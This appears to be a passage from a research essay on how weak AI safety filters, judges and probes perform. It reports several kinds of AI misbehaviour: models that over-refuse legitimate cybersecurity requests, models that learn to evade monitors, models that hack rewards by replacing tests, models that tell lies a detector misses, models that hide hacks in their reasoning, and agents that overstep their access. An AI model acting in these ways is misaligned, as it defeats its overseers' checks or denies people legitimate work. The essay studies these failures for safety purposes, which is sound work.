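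Human review added little mainly because testers refused so few commands of any kind. Even if their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of six, and the combined rate would have been only 90.5%. A reviewer who independently caught half of all dangerous commands would have raised it to 94.5%. The experiment therefore shows only that inattentive human review adds very little to auto mode.

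Classifiers can miss the same harmful actions, which limits the benefit of combining them. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of checks on a collection of agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two of the checks were Claude models acting as judges, and each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%. They actually both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. Multiplying the miss rates would therefore have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of almost five. Adding a third Claude model only reduced the number of misses from 29 to 26.

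A cruder check helped far more. Its 174 rules search an action's text for suspicious patterns, and by themselves they missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, slightly more than either judge. But only 1.3% of the harmful actions got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

The judges' misses overlap partly because some actions are hard for any language model to assess. Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap this explains, and estimates run from 32% to 62% depending on the method. Using judges from different companies didn't help much. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with the other judges, their misses overlapped about as much as those of the Claude models.

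Testing a check on its own can't show how much it overlaps with other checks. In one of Yang's comparisons, extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the rule set was combined with any three of the judges, the extra rules made no difference, because the judges were already stopping the actions those rules caught.

The result for rules and judges is encouraging but not conclusive. With 560 harmful actions, Yang couldn't establish statistically that their misses are independent. The rules' developers had also seen many of the test actions and had added rules for some they missed. On a separate set about cloud systems and other areas the rules didn't cover, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions. So even if rules and judges miss different actions, the rules may not catch many of the ones the judges miss. The test also didn't include attempts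 to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them all. In a test that did involve attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that seven stacked safeguards didn't fail independently, though they note that correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer without eliminating it.

A model refuses some harmful prompts on its own, and a filter may mostly block those same prompts. Wang and colleagues tried a range of jailbreak methods on Llama-3-8B, a small downloadable model, and on average 23.7% of attempts succeeded without a filter. Two of the filters they tested missed similar shares of the jailbreak prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard missed 59.7%, and GradSafe, which looks for signs of unsafe prompts inside the model, missed 64.0%. Yet Prompt Guard reduced the success rate to 16.3%, while GradSafe reduced it only to 22.4%. Most of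 the prompts GradSafe blocked must have been bound to fail anyway. Prompt Guard's advantage came largely from a single jailbreak method, whose success rate it cut from 49% to zero.

Counting layers is harder still when one of them can refer uncertain cases to a person. Yang's judges could answer "review" instead of allowing or blocking an action, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every review counted as a catch, but 9.8% if none did. The true rate depends on the reviewer. One who refused dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would stop only about six of the 47, leaving a miss rate of nearly 9%. If reviews don't count as catches, 19 harmful actions got past all four judges, and the pattern rules caught 17 of them.

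## Does training against a weak filter produce models that fail more subtly?

The composition effect makes the failures that get past a filter subtler on average, even if the model never changes. If developers also use the filter's verdicts in training, the model may learn to fail in ways the filter misses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, called this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give everyone heroin. If its programmers add a penalty for heroin, it still has the same goal, so it may switch to the most similar plan the penalty doesn't cover, such as giving everyone cocaine. A penalty for cocaine would then move it to the next closest plan.

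A patch can still work if an honest plan now serves the goal better than any remaining bad plan, because the AI will then switch to the honest one. The argument therefore depends on how well the bad plans serve the goal once the penalty is in place, and on whether the AI finds the ones the penalty doesn't cover.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts at many tasks are scored and it becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Baum considers an agent that gains reward for finishing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training favors agents that treat the rule as an obstacle instead of as information about what the developers want. More training can then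 make an agent less safe, because the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor. Baum also doubts that separate training in good behavior would solve the problem, because an agent that can tell this training from its ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during that training.

Baum's example is an AI model's unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke in to get the answer key to a cybersecurity test. One suggested explanation is reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. But the incident can't show whether the model learned to evade detection because of a monitor, since that takes experiments in which only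 the monitor differs.

### Four ways to use a verdict

Some uses of a filter put much more pressure on a model than others.

When training penalizes every attempt that the filter flags, misbehavior that the filter misses scores higher than similar misbehavior that it catches. Training therefore gradually reveals the filter's blind spots.

Screening removes flagged attempts from the training data without penalizing the model for them. The model still learns only from the attempts that passed, including any misbehavior the filter missed.

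A company can also use a filter to choose which version of a model to release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version misbehaves openly in 10 of 1,000 tests and another misbehaves subtly in 20. A filter that catches 90% of open misbehavior and 5% of subtle misbehavior will flag the first version about nine times and the second about once. If the company releases the version with fewer flags, it will choose the one that misbehaves twice as often, even though neither has learned to evade the filter. Choosing once among a few versions is weak pressure, but the effect would build up if the company based each new model on the last version it chose.

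Finally, a filter can block an action while an agent is working, and the agent can try a different one. (Claude Code's auto mode tells the agent not to work around a block and stops it after several blocks.) Retrying doesn't change the model, so whatever the agent discovers is lost when the session ends, unless the company later trains on the session's records.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a form of penalty in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, and Wong and colleagues tested both penalties and screening. Neither team tested choosing between versions or retrying within a session, so their results don't show how much evasion those methods would cause.

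### Training against a lie detector

Companies often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, which rewards lying if people prefer a reassuring lie they can't check. Cundy and Gleave asked whether warning these people with a lie detector would make the chatbot honest or teach it to fool the detector.

They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a company's finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's notes record that the app showed unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened.

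The detector was a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the questions and then simulated people's choices on the rest. They assigned relative preferences of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie, so the simulated people chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

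If the detector catches a share *p* of lies, and its misses are random, a lie earns on average

2 × (1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*.

This equals the reward for the truth when *p* is one third. A model that maximized its reward would lie if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies and tell the truth if it caught more.

In the experiment, the detector had to catch far more than that. Cundy and Gleave first used GRPO, an online training method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the original data, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers.

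The one-third threshold fails because the misses weren't random. The detection rate is an average over the lies in the data, but the model could favor the kinds of lies the detector missed. Suppose a detector catches every lie written in seven styles and none written in three others. It catches 70% of a balanced collection, but a model that uses only the other three styles earns 2 every time. In one run, Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a detector that caught 57% of the original lies. Afterwards, 93% of the model's answers were lies, and nearly all of those lies scored below the level that triggered an alarm.

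The model had become dishonest in a way that the detector missed at this setting, but many of those lies still scored well above truthful answers. A developer could have caught them by lowering the alarm threshold and accepting more false alarms.

The detector also didn't create the incentive to lie, since the simulated people already preferred undetected lies. Without any detector, lying would have earned even more reward. So the experiment shows that a detector can fail to stop the lying and still lead to lies it can't detect, but not that a weak detector is worse than none.

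With detection rates above about 90%, the models mostly told the truth. At 95%, only 8% of one model's answers were lies. But a 95% detector still has blind spots, and a model that found them would earn 2 for every lie. Cundy and Gleave suggest that training didn't reveal these blind spots. The scores came from a reward model, a second model that had learned to predict people's choices, and its scores apparently didn't reflect the few lies that got through. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model that learned from the exact scores, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate.

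With larger models, a detection rate of 90% may be less safe than it looks in this experiment. Larger models learn patterns from fewer examples, and Cundy and Gleave expect larger reward models to pick up on rarer misses. But they also found that detectors of this kind work better on larger models, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger. Models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

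#### The effect of the training method

Cundy and Gleave also tried DPO, which trains a model on a fixed collection of paired answers. The model doesn't generate answers during this training, so it gets no direct feedback on which of its lies the detector would miss. The share of deceptive answers rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. It was 15% with a detector that caught 82% of lies.

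That result supports Yudkowsky's argument in one respect, because a model that didn't search for the nearest unblocked strategy mostly failed to find it. But developers can't simply switch to DPO, because online methods usually produce better models, and many tasks companies now train agents on, such as fixing software, require the model to try things and see whether they work.

#### Staying close to the original model

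Online training usually includes a second penalty, which grows as the model's answers drift from those of the starting model. Developers mainly think of it as protection against nonsense, but Cundy and Gleave found that it also kept models honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers. As they strengthened the penalty, lying fell toward zero. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

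A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model works only if that model is fairly honest. It also limits what the model can learn about its real task, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker penalties.

The detector's alarm threshold is easier to change. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it raised false alarms on one truthful answer in 1,000, and about 91% when it raised them on one in 100. In this experiment, allowing ten times as many false alarms made the difference between a model that could easily end up lying habitually and one that was mostly honest.

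### Random errors and patterned errors

Cundy and Gleave's result suggests that a filter's average accuracy matters less in training than whether its errors follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues tested this directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on three tasks that each contained a loophole:

- In a coding task, the model could pass without solving the problem by replacing the tests that graded its program.
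- In a medical task, patients sometimes suggested a wrong diagnosis, and the model earned half marks for agreeing with it.
- In a biography task, the scoring gave extra weight to detail, so it paid to invent facts.

The researchers didn't prompt or prepare the model to use the loopholes. They ran every experiment ten times, shuffling the training data differently each time. On the standard coding problems with no monitor, all ten runs ended in reward hacking.

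They then tried different monitors. One was a judge, a much larger language model that rated each answer. Another was a probe, a small classifier that read the internal activations of the model being trained. A flagged answer lost 3 points, the same number that a correct program earned. Most runs still ended in reward hacking.

To find out whether the monitors were just too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues made artificial ones. They took the true labels for whether each answer was a hack and flipped some at random until the labels were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. A model can't learn to exploit these errors, because nothing about an answer predicts whether the monitor will get it wrong. The 90% and 70% versions prevented hacking and preserved the model's ability to solve problems at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

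#### The reward arithmetic

A program in the coding task earned 0.5 points if it ran and another 3 if it passed the tests, so a successful hack earned 3.5. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks and deducts 3 points for each lowers that average to 0.8. Around the time hacking began to rise sharply, the model could solve about 35% of the problems without hacking, so an honest attempt earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. The same monitor wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, which lowers the average by 0.3 to 1.25, still more than a hack earns.

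Wong and colleagues made this calculation for the 90% monitor. The other rows below apply it to the rest, using the error rates they measured for the judge and the probe before training.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
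| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Hacking still earns 0.75 points more than honest work with the 70% monitor, but almost the same with the judge. If the judge had kept missing a third of hacks at random, it should therefore have discouraged hacking more than the monitor did, but it did no better. Its initial miss rate can't explain that, so its errors must have become worse or easier to exploit during training.

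The probe's poor result is less surprising, because its error rates gave hacking a 0.71-point advantage before the model had learned any evasion, about the same as with the 70% monitor. A developer who saw a probe like this fail might blame evasion when the penalties had been too rare to deter hacking.

The same arithmetic gives the accuracy that a monitor with random errors needs. If the model can honestly solve a share *s* of the problems, hacking and honest work earn the same average reward when the monitor's accuracy is 1 − *s*/2. The monitor has to be 90% accurate at a solve rate of 20%, 82.5% accurate at 35%, and 75% accurate at 50%. The required accuracy falls as the solve rate rises because a model that can solve more problems honestly gains less from hacking.

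Wong and colleagues' results with easier problems agree with this. On a set where the model initially solved 49% of problems instead of 20%, only six in ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and hacking started about 70 training steps later. Doubling the training length made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. The arithmetic can't fully explain this result, because an unmonitored hack earns 3.5 points however easy the problems are. The researchers think frequent rewards for correct answers also make it harder for hacking to take over.

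#### Other judges missed the same hacks

The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs against it. Wong and colleagues also showed the answers to three judges they had never used in training those models, and the accuracy of these judges fell by 30% to 34%.

Part of this drop can be explained without evasion. All four judges were worse at recognizing hacks than honest answers from the start, and hacks were much more common late in training. Even if every late answer had been a hack, the judges' original error rates would explain a drop of only about 18 points each for the training judge and GLM 5.1, 5 for Kimi K2.5 and 3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kimi's accuracy fell by 33% and DeepSeek's by 34%, so most of the drop for those two must come from hacks that were harder to recognize than the earlier ones.

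Training produced these correlated misses. A company might train a model against one judge and use a different one for the final safety test to get an independent check. In these runs, the second judge would have missed many of the same hacks. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better instructions might not have shared the weakness.

Several surface features in the text of the hacks became more common when the judge was used as a penalty, and one rose from 5% of hacks to 29%. But each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so none of them explains much by itself.

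#### Changes inside the model

The model came to evade the probe in two stages. It first settled on hacks that the probe had always been bad at recognizing. Its internal activations shifted only after hacking was common, and the probe then gave the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues consider this shift more worrying because other safety tools also read a model's activations, and if those tools stopped working, the failure would not be visible in the text. In these runs, the shift was mostly limited to the network layer that the probe read and a nearby layer.

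One run is particularly troubling because the probe became worse at catching hacks even though the model never took up hacking. The researchers had set the probe to be very sensitive, and at first it flagged about 60% of the answers, all of them wrongly. The penalties for these false alarms shifted the model's activations until the probe flagged almost nothing. Anyone watching the run would have seen a well-behaved model and a monitor that was becoming more accurate. But when the researchers tested the probe on hacks from other runs, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%.

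False alarms can damage a monitor even if the model isn't misbehaving. In this run, the training removed much of the monitor's ability to catch a failure that hadn't happened yet. It is only one run, but it bears on the usual worry that training against weak filters teaches misbehaving models to hide what they do.

### Light penalties, heavy penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues tried halving the penalty and setting the monitor to flag fewer answers, but neither change reduced hacking. The models hacked without first learning to avoid the monitor and accepted the occasional penalty. At the probe's error rates from before training, a hack is still worth about 2.7 points under the half-size penalty, compared with about 1.4 for an honest attempt, so a model has little need to evade the monitor.

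Training against a weak filter with a light penalty therefore doesn't make clumsy failures subtler. It prevents very few of them, but developers can still see the problem.

Stronger penalties and more sensitive monitors reduced hacking, but when the monitors were probes, they also caused larger shifts in the model's activations. The most extreme version doubled the penalty and scaled it to the monitor's score, so almost every answer received some penalty. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up producing only wrong answers, such as programs that made no attempt at the task. The monitor gave these answers low scores, so they earned more reward than trying to solve the problems.

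Screening drops flagged answers from the calculation instead of penalizing the model for them. With probes, this completely prevented the shift in activations. It didn't always prevent hacking, because hacks the probe was already bad at recognizing stayed in the training data and earned full reward. With judges, screening was no better than penalties.

Wong and colleagues also screened with the true labels, which removed every answer labeled a hack from training, but hacking still took over in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests *and* failed to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests and also solved the problem passed the screen and earned full reward. The model learned from these answers to replace the tests, and it kept doing so when it couldn't solve the problem.

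This screen had a miss rate of zero by its own definition. It resembles the exact-match filters for copied text, which blocked every exact copy but let near-copies through. But the narrow definition did more damage here, because the model was also trained on every answer that passed. Screening only removed the examples it caught, whereas a penalty would at least have taught the model that hacks were bad.

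### What better monitors achieved

Wong and colleagues applied these results to the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe that screened answers instead of penalizing them.

| Task | Monitor | Change in reward hacking compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Improved probe | −22.4% |
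| Medical chat | Improved judge | −23.2% |
| Biographies | Improved probe | −9% |
| Biographies | Improved judge | −86.2% |

On the medical task, both improved monitors reduced sycophantic answers to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The judge did this without lowering medical accuracy, while the probe lowered it by about one percentage point. Neither the original medical probe nor either of the original biography monitors had reduced hacking at all.

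The −86.2% figure makes the biography result look better than it was. The improved judge stopped the model from filling its biographies with made-up claims, and the average share of claims found to be true rose to 32%, from 11% without a monitor. A model trained without the loophole reached 49%. So the monitor prevented most of the hacking, but the model still learned less than it could have.

The improved medical probe caught 75% of the hacks in a test before training, compared with 18% for the original, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of the other answers. That error rate would be unacceptable in a chatbot, because the filter would block about half of the honest replies. It is tolerable when screening training data, where a false alarm only wastes an example and a developer can generate more.

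A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to its performance in training. Before training, the Qwen judge was 85.7% accurate on coding answers and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, was 85.2% accurate. But after training, models trained against the Qwen judge solved only 12.7% of the test problems, slightly more than before, while those trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though this result is tentative because there were only four judges. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen and hurt GLM.

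Training against one monitor prevented hacking without teaching the model to evade it, but under unrealistic conditions. The researchers trained a probe on answers from three runs that had ended in hacking, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. The model didn't hack, and its activations didn't shift. On seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe. A company can't normally train a large model once to collect its failures, then repeat exactly the same run with a probe trained on them.

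### Penalizing a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model read it for signs of misbehavior. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that this can work far better than checking only an agent's actions and final answers. GPT-4o, a weaker model, could spot reward hacking by the reasoning model o3-mini because o3-mini often wrote down what it was doing.

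Using the same monitor as a penalty produced more capable and better-behaved agents after a small amount of training. After more training, the agents kept hacking but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that developers should reward or penalize only the final result, and never what they learn from inspecting how the model got there, because otherwise they lose that information when they need it most.

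Google later broke this rule by accident, as its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

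The number of hidden hacks rose along with their share, so the model hadn't just replaced open hacks with honest work. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, of which 112 went unmentioned. If hacks increased as much as the signs of them did, there were 1,260 at the end. About 459 of those went unmentioned, four times as many as before, while the number of openly mentioned hacks fell only from 888 to about 801. Even if the total hadn't risen at all, 364 would have gone unmentioned.

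The penalty also seems to be the cause. In a comparable run where it couldn't affect the reasoning, the amount of language about hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison shows that the penalty made hacking harder to see, but not whether it increased hacking itself, which may rise during training for other reasons.

A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the model's reasoning would have missed 11% of hacks at the start and 36% at the end. It would still have caught nearly two thirds at the end, so Google's result is less dramatic than the title of Mowshowitz's post. But the result comes from a leading company's own training, where nobody had set out to demonstrate the problem.

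Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning may not fully solve the problem. Wong and colleagues cite 2026 research that found that penalizing only a model's final output can also make its reasoning less revealing. Google's comparison run showed no such effect, so the effect probably depends on the training.

### Which weaknesses does training exploit?

These experiments support Yudkowsky's argument under three fairly specific conditions. The filter's misses must follow a pattern that the model can match, misbehavior that fits the pattern must earn more reward than honest work, and the model must produce that misbehavior often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it. Cundy and Gleave's models mostly stayed honest when evasive lies were too rare to affect the reward, when the training gave the models no chance to try them, or when a strong drift penalty discouraged them.

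Random misses make misbehavior less likely to be penalized, but they don make it subtler. If a monitor overlooks three hacks in ten at random, a model may decide that hacking is worth the risk, but it gains nothing by changing how it hacks. A high rate of random misses is therefore less dangerous in training than a lower rate of misses that follow a clear pattern.

Most filters that take little compute make predictable mistakes. A keyword list misses everything that isn't on the list, and a judge makes similar mistakes on similar text. Because these filters take so little compute, developers can apply them to every attempt, which gives the model many chances to find what the filter misses. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, each run produced about 100,000 answers.

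Carefully reviewing a small random sample instead would make most of the misses random, because the model can't tell which of its answers the reviewer will read. But the penalty would have to be much larger to deter anything. In the coding task, a reviewer who checked one answer in ten and never made a mistake would need a penalty of more than 19.5 points to make honest work score better on average, compared with the 3 points used in the study. Reviewers also have blind spots, and with a penalty that large, each false alarm would severely punish an honest answer. None of these studies tested this kind of review.

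The experiments with lie detectors, judges and probes used artificial tasks and small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. The models Wong and colleagues trained didn't write out any reasoning. The researchers knew every loophole in advance and could label the hacks, which a company training a large agent on thousands of different tasks can't do. A more capable model might find rarer gaps or disguise its failures better, but more capable judges might leave fewer gaps. The exact thresholds, such as Cundy and Gleave's 70%, almost certainly won't carry over to other models and tasks.

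The results also don't apply to every weak filter. A filter that screens a finished product's messages or commands doesn't train the model to evade it, as long as the company keeps the filter's verdicts out of training. But if a later team uses the filter's logs to choose the next model's training conversations, that model can learn evasion.

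## When is a weak safeguard worth its cost?

A filter that isn't used in training can still do harm by blocking people who have done nothing wrong. Security professionals are wrongly blocked more often than most users, because defending a computer system raises many of the same questions as attacking one.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All were legitimate, but three language models refused 12.2% of them, if answers too vague to be useful count as refusals. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs.

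Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. But judging from those rates, only about one request in 20 contained such a word, so most refusals must have had another cause. The researchers also found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusals far better than its vocabulary did.

Students who said they had permission were refused more often (21.8% compared with 11.6%). When the researchers removed the statement and kept the task, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statement itself probably caused much of the increase. The rest may be partly because students mentioned permission mostly when a request looked suspicious. Attackers often claim to have permission too, and the models may have learned to treat the claim as a trick.

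Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about what the user intends. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) prefer to judge requests by their technical substance, weighing how much a request helps attackers against how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. This approach is harder to fool than judging intent, since anyone can claim to be a defender. But attackers and defenders sometimes send the same request, and a company that looks only at substance then has to help both or neither.

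The 12.2% figure comes from 2024 models and measures refusals by the models themselves. The best-documented case of separate filters on a recent model is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Its filters pass flagged requests to a less capable model, and Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate differed widely between users, because the filters initially covered almost all of biology. SC Media quotes the head of an IBM security research team, who complained that Fable 5 wouldn't even read a blog post if it was tangentially related to cybersecurity.

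In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new filter that reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the original fallbacks were therefore unnecessary. The company had accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't give miss rates for the two versions. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate filtering and how much from letting more harmful requests through.

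Anthropic also loosened its cybersecurity filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic says the filters on a later model, Fable 5.1, raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than those on the less capable Opus 5.

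### Delay and diverted effort

Defenders can apply for looser filters. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. On some cloud services, approved applicants wait about five more business days for access to Claude Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. Applicants must verify their identity, and most must let Anthropic retain their data. The wait is manageable for a team planning next month's security review but too long for one responding to a break-in. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that such restrictions slow the response to attacks while the attackers use models without them.

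A refusal may do more than delay an automated defender. A person who is refused can reword the request or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently and report the job as finished.

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), the developer ./techtipsy describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. One blog post can't show how common this is, but TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies toward open models too. Legitimate users who switch also lose the filter's protection against their own accidents.

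Filters can also hinder outside scrutiny. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

Filters take staff time as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before Fable 5's launch, the company moved people from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It doesn't specify what work they left, so this isn't evidence that a stronger measure suffered. Anthropic also intends these filters to withstand determined attackers, which takes far more work than building a weak safeguard. A weak filter is more likely to do harm indirectly, if a company that has installed one puts off backups or tighter access controls.

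### What counts as a benefit

A simple formula for the value of a filter is:

net benefit = harm prevented − cost of false alarms − harm added by complacency or selection

In the formula, "complacency" stands for risk compensation, and "selection" stands for the extra hidden failures that can result when a company uses the filter's verdicts to choose or train its models. The composition effect doesn't belong in the formula, because it adds no failures.

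How much harm a safeguard prevents depends on what people could do without the model. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filters, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and showed how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access to it. Anthropic then found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could show how to exploit the same one.

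Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. By Anthropic's own account, then, the filter withholds little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. The filter may still have been worthwhile for the company, which was working with the government to get the model back on the market.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that takes alternatives into account. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A filter can therefore lose its value without getting worse at catching misuse, while its false alarms do as much harm as before.

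### The same filter in two settings

Suppose AI agents attempt a million actions, including 500 accidents that would cost $1,000 each and 5 deliberate harms that would cost $50,000 each. A filter stops 80% of the accidents and 10% of the deliberate harms. It also raises 4,000 false alarms, about the same rate as Claude Code's auto mode. Each false alarm costs $1 because the agent tries another way.

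In a second case, everything is the same except that each deliberate harm would cost $50 million.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the filter | $750,000 | $250,500,000 |
| Harm prevented | $425,000 | $25,400,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Saving, before any added harm | $421,000 | $25,396,000 |
| Harm that remains | $325,000 | $225,100,000 |
| Rise in remaining harm that would cancel the saving | 130% | 11% |

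In the first case the filter is clearly worth having. Complacency and selection would have to more than double the remaining harm to cancel the saving, and the evidence on risk compensation gives little reason to expect that. The result also hardly depends on how well the filter stops attacks, because it would still save $396,000 if it stopped none of them.

The saving in the second case is about 60 times larger but much less certain. Almost all of it comes from stopping 10% of five attacks, or half an attack on average. If the filter has an independent 10% chance of stopping each attack, there is a 59% chance that it stops none of the five. The company would need data from many more attacks to tell a 10% catch rate from zero. If the rate is zero, a rise of less than 0.2% in the remaining harm would cancel what little saving is left.

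An 11% rise is also easy to imagine. It amounts to one more successful attack for every two million actions, which could happen if a manager gives the agents access to a payment system because the filter is there. The filter may still be worth keeping for the accidents it catches, but the company shouldn't give its agents more access because of it.

False alarms matter more in the first case. They would cancel the saving if each cost about $106 instead of $1, which is plausible if each one interrupts a skilled professional for about an hour. In the second case, each would have to cost $6,350 to cancel the saving.

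How much a company loses by diverting effort to the filter depends on what else the same people could have built. Suppose they have time to build either the filter or a stricter access system that stops 30% of the attacks and no accidents. In the first case, the access system would save $75,000, far less than the filter. In the second case, it would save $75 million, so choosing the filter would leave the company almost $50 million worse off.

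### Warnings that a filter can hide

Accidents do damage, but they also reveal that something is wrong. If a filter silently blocks an agent's repeated attempts to delete live databases, it prevents the damage, but nobody has a reason to ask why the agent keeps trying.

In the first invented case, the filter reduces completed accidents from 500 to 100. Suppose a new version of the agent is twice as accident-prone and attempts 1,000. The filter stops 800, leaving 200, which is still well below the 500 the company had before installing the filter. A manager comparing 200 with 500 would conclude that things had improved, even though the agent had become twice as dangerous wherever the filter doesn't cover it.

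A record of blocked attempts preserves the warning only if someone reads it. The filter originally blocked about 400 accidents and 4,000 harmless actions. When the blocked accidents double to 800, total blocks rise by only 9%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation. Checking a random sample of the blocks would give a reviewer a much clearer signal, because the share that were real accidents would rise from 9% to 17%.

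Aviation has long collected warnings of this kind. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can confidentially report near misses to a system run by NASA, so that others can fix a problem before it causes a crash. A blocked command resembles a near miss, but a filter's log contains only what the filter recognized, while a pilot can report a danger that no instrument detected. A company therefore also needs to collect reports from users and closely review some of the actions that the filter allowed.

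Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior. One agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Some of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode were near misses too, because an employee had blocked them. Anthropic could use these near misses to estimate the filter's miss rate only because it had recorded them.

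Records of deliberate misuse are useful in a similar way. Anthropic (2026) says it used misuse cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence about them with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. It retains all traffic for Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false alarms. This is a drawback for legitimate users with confidential material, and the developer who moved to GLM 5.3 had objected to the retention rules for Anthropic's verification program. Companies must also be careful when training on these records, because training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its failures.

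### Testing a filter fairly

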